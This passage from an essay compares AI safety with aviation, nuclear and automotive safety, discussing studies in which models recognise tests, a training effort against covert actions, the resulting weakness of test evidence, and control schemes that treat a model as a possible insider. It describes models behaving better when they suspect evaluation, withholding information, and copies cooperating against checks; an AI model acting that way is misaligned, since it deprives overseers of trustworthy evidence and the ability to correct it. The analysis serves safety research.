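The cookies are probably safe because people have long experience with coworkers and know that poisoners are very rare. Nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for evidence that could count against the theory. Researchers can get some by checking whether AI systems behave differently when they classify a situation as a test.

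### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and organisations took a long time to adapt. They expect AI to spread slowly in fields where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders checked it in a hospital. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

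That failure looks much more like Challenger's than like a plot, and investigators could explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI failures will be like this. They also think safety shouldn't depend on getting the model's values right. An organisation can limit what a system can access, monitor it, and arrange for it to stop safely, as factories do with dangerous machinery. A system would have to prove reliable on less important work before anyone gave it control over something important. They treat possible deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release.

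This is a sensible description of how a careful hospital or airline would adopt AI. It is less convincing about AI companies, which give new systems considerable freedom during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, before any customer could decide how cautiously to use them. Also, a record on less important work is good evidence only if the system would behave the same way when more was at stake.

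### A fault that waits

In his reply to Aaronson, Scott Alexander doubted that an AI would fail the way other technologies do. He wrote that other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways, and that an AI that simply blew up would be no worse than a faulty aircraft. He worried that a faulty AI might appear to work well, wait, and cause harm once people depended on it, when there might be millions of copies.

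Other technologies can also fail in ways that few people expect. Hardly anyone at Chernobyl predicted that the shutdown button would make things worse. But the reactor had no ability to conceal the fault, so anyone who ran the right test would have found it every time.

Machines can be built to conceal their faults. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. People had written the software deliberately, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge those responsible. An AI system might learn to behave this way without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no specific line of code to find.

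### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. They asked models to judge which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

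Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also noticed tests without being asked about them. When an automated system put the model through staged situations, the model remarked in about 13% of them that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train such behaviour away. They looked for covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in 26 tests. The training cut the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But the retrained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

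By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was affecting safety assessments. Apollo examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious new misbehaviour. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test, Apollo did not think the results were strong evidence about its values either way. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

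These findings mean that a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere than a pump's would be. They don't show that the models were hiding harmful goals. Many tests are contrived, and a model that has read about AI safety would almost certainly notice. It could then behave differently without having harmful goals, just as people drive more carefully behind a police car without planning a crime.

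### What this does to safety evidence

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if faulty models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous fault. The developer's tests catch 95% of the faulty models that don't recognise that they are being tested, and every sound model passes. A faulty model that does recognise the tests behaves well and passes too.

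| Faulty models that recognise the tests | Chance that a faulty model passes | Chance that a model is faulty after passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% |
| Half | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

The first row always applies to a rocket. In the second row, passing the tests still makes a fault less likely, but a model that passes is about ten times as likely to be faulty as the developer would estimate from the first row. More tests of the same kind would catch the remaining faulty models that don't recognise them, but this would barely help, because the chance of a fault could never fall below 5.3%. In the third row, the tests don't help at all.

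The same problem affects calculations that combine safeguards. Two copies of an AI model are even less independent than two pumps with the same wrong seal, because the copies share all their faults and could also cooperate. A developer who used one copy to check another and multiplied their error rates could get a reassuringly low failure rate with very little justification.

Häggström goes further and calls such testing circular, because a result can be trusted only if the model can't or won't deceive the testers, which is much of what the tests are supposed to establish. He says the tests are, strictly speaking, useless. This seems too strong for now. Models still fail many tests, which gives developers something to correct, and researchers have begun to check a model's internal activity as well as its answers. His argument does apply to a company that tests only behaviour and treats a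 clean result from a very capable model as proof of safety.

### Intelligent opponents in aviation and nuclear security

Defenders of the comparison can reply that aviation and nuclear power have dealt with intelligent opponents for decades, using measures that don't require knowing what anyone is thinking. Airports search passengers, and crews lock the cockpit door. American reactor operators must be able to defend their plants against a defined group of attackers, and a mock attack force tests them at least every three years. Nuclear weapons crews work in pairs so that nobody is alone with a weapon.

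The best reply to the claim that only passive machines can be made safe is that safeguards can be designed for a machine that may try to defeat them. Some AI researchers already do this. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed treating a capable model much as a bank treats an employee who might be a thief. They assumed that the model could be working against its overseers, and had a separate team play its part to test the safeguards. Developers also have some advantages over a bank, because they can record everything a model does, run it thousands of times in the same situation, and examine its internal activity.

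Measures to stop deliberate attacks also have a mixed record against insiders. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted strong cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his illness from the airline locked his captain out behind such a door and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Reactor guards know in advance when a mock attack is coming, so those exercises, too, test people who know they are being tested.

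These defences work partly because attackers are human. They are about as clever as the guards, they need to sleep, and their numbers are limited. The American rules specify the strongest attack that a reactor's owner must be able to resist, and leave anything stronger to the government. A superintelligence would be capable of a stronger attack than any such rule could specify, and no government has a force that could be relied on to stop it.

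The risk figures from these industries don't carry over to AI either, because they cover only accidental failures. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, it explicitly left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk. The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit likewise covers failures of aircraft systems, not hijackings. An AI developer can still borrow locks, guards and mock attacks from these industries.
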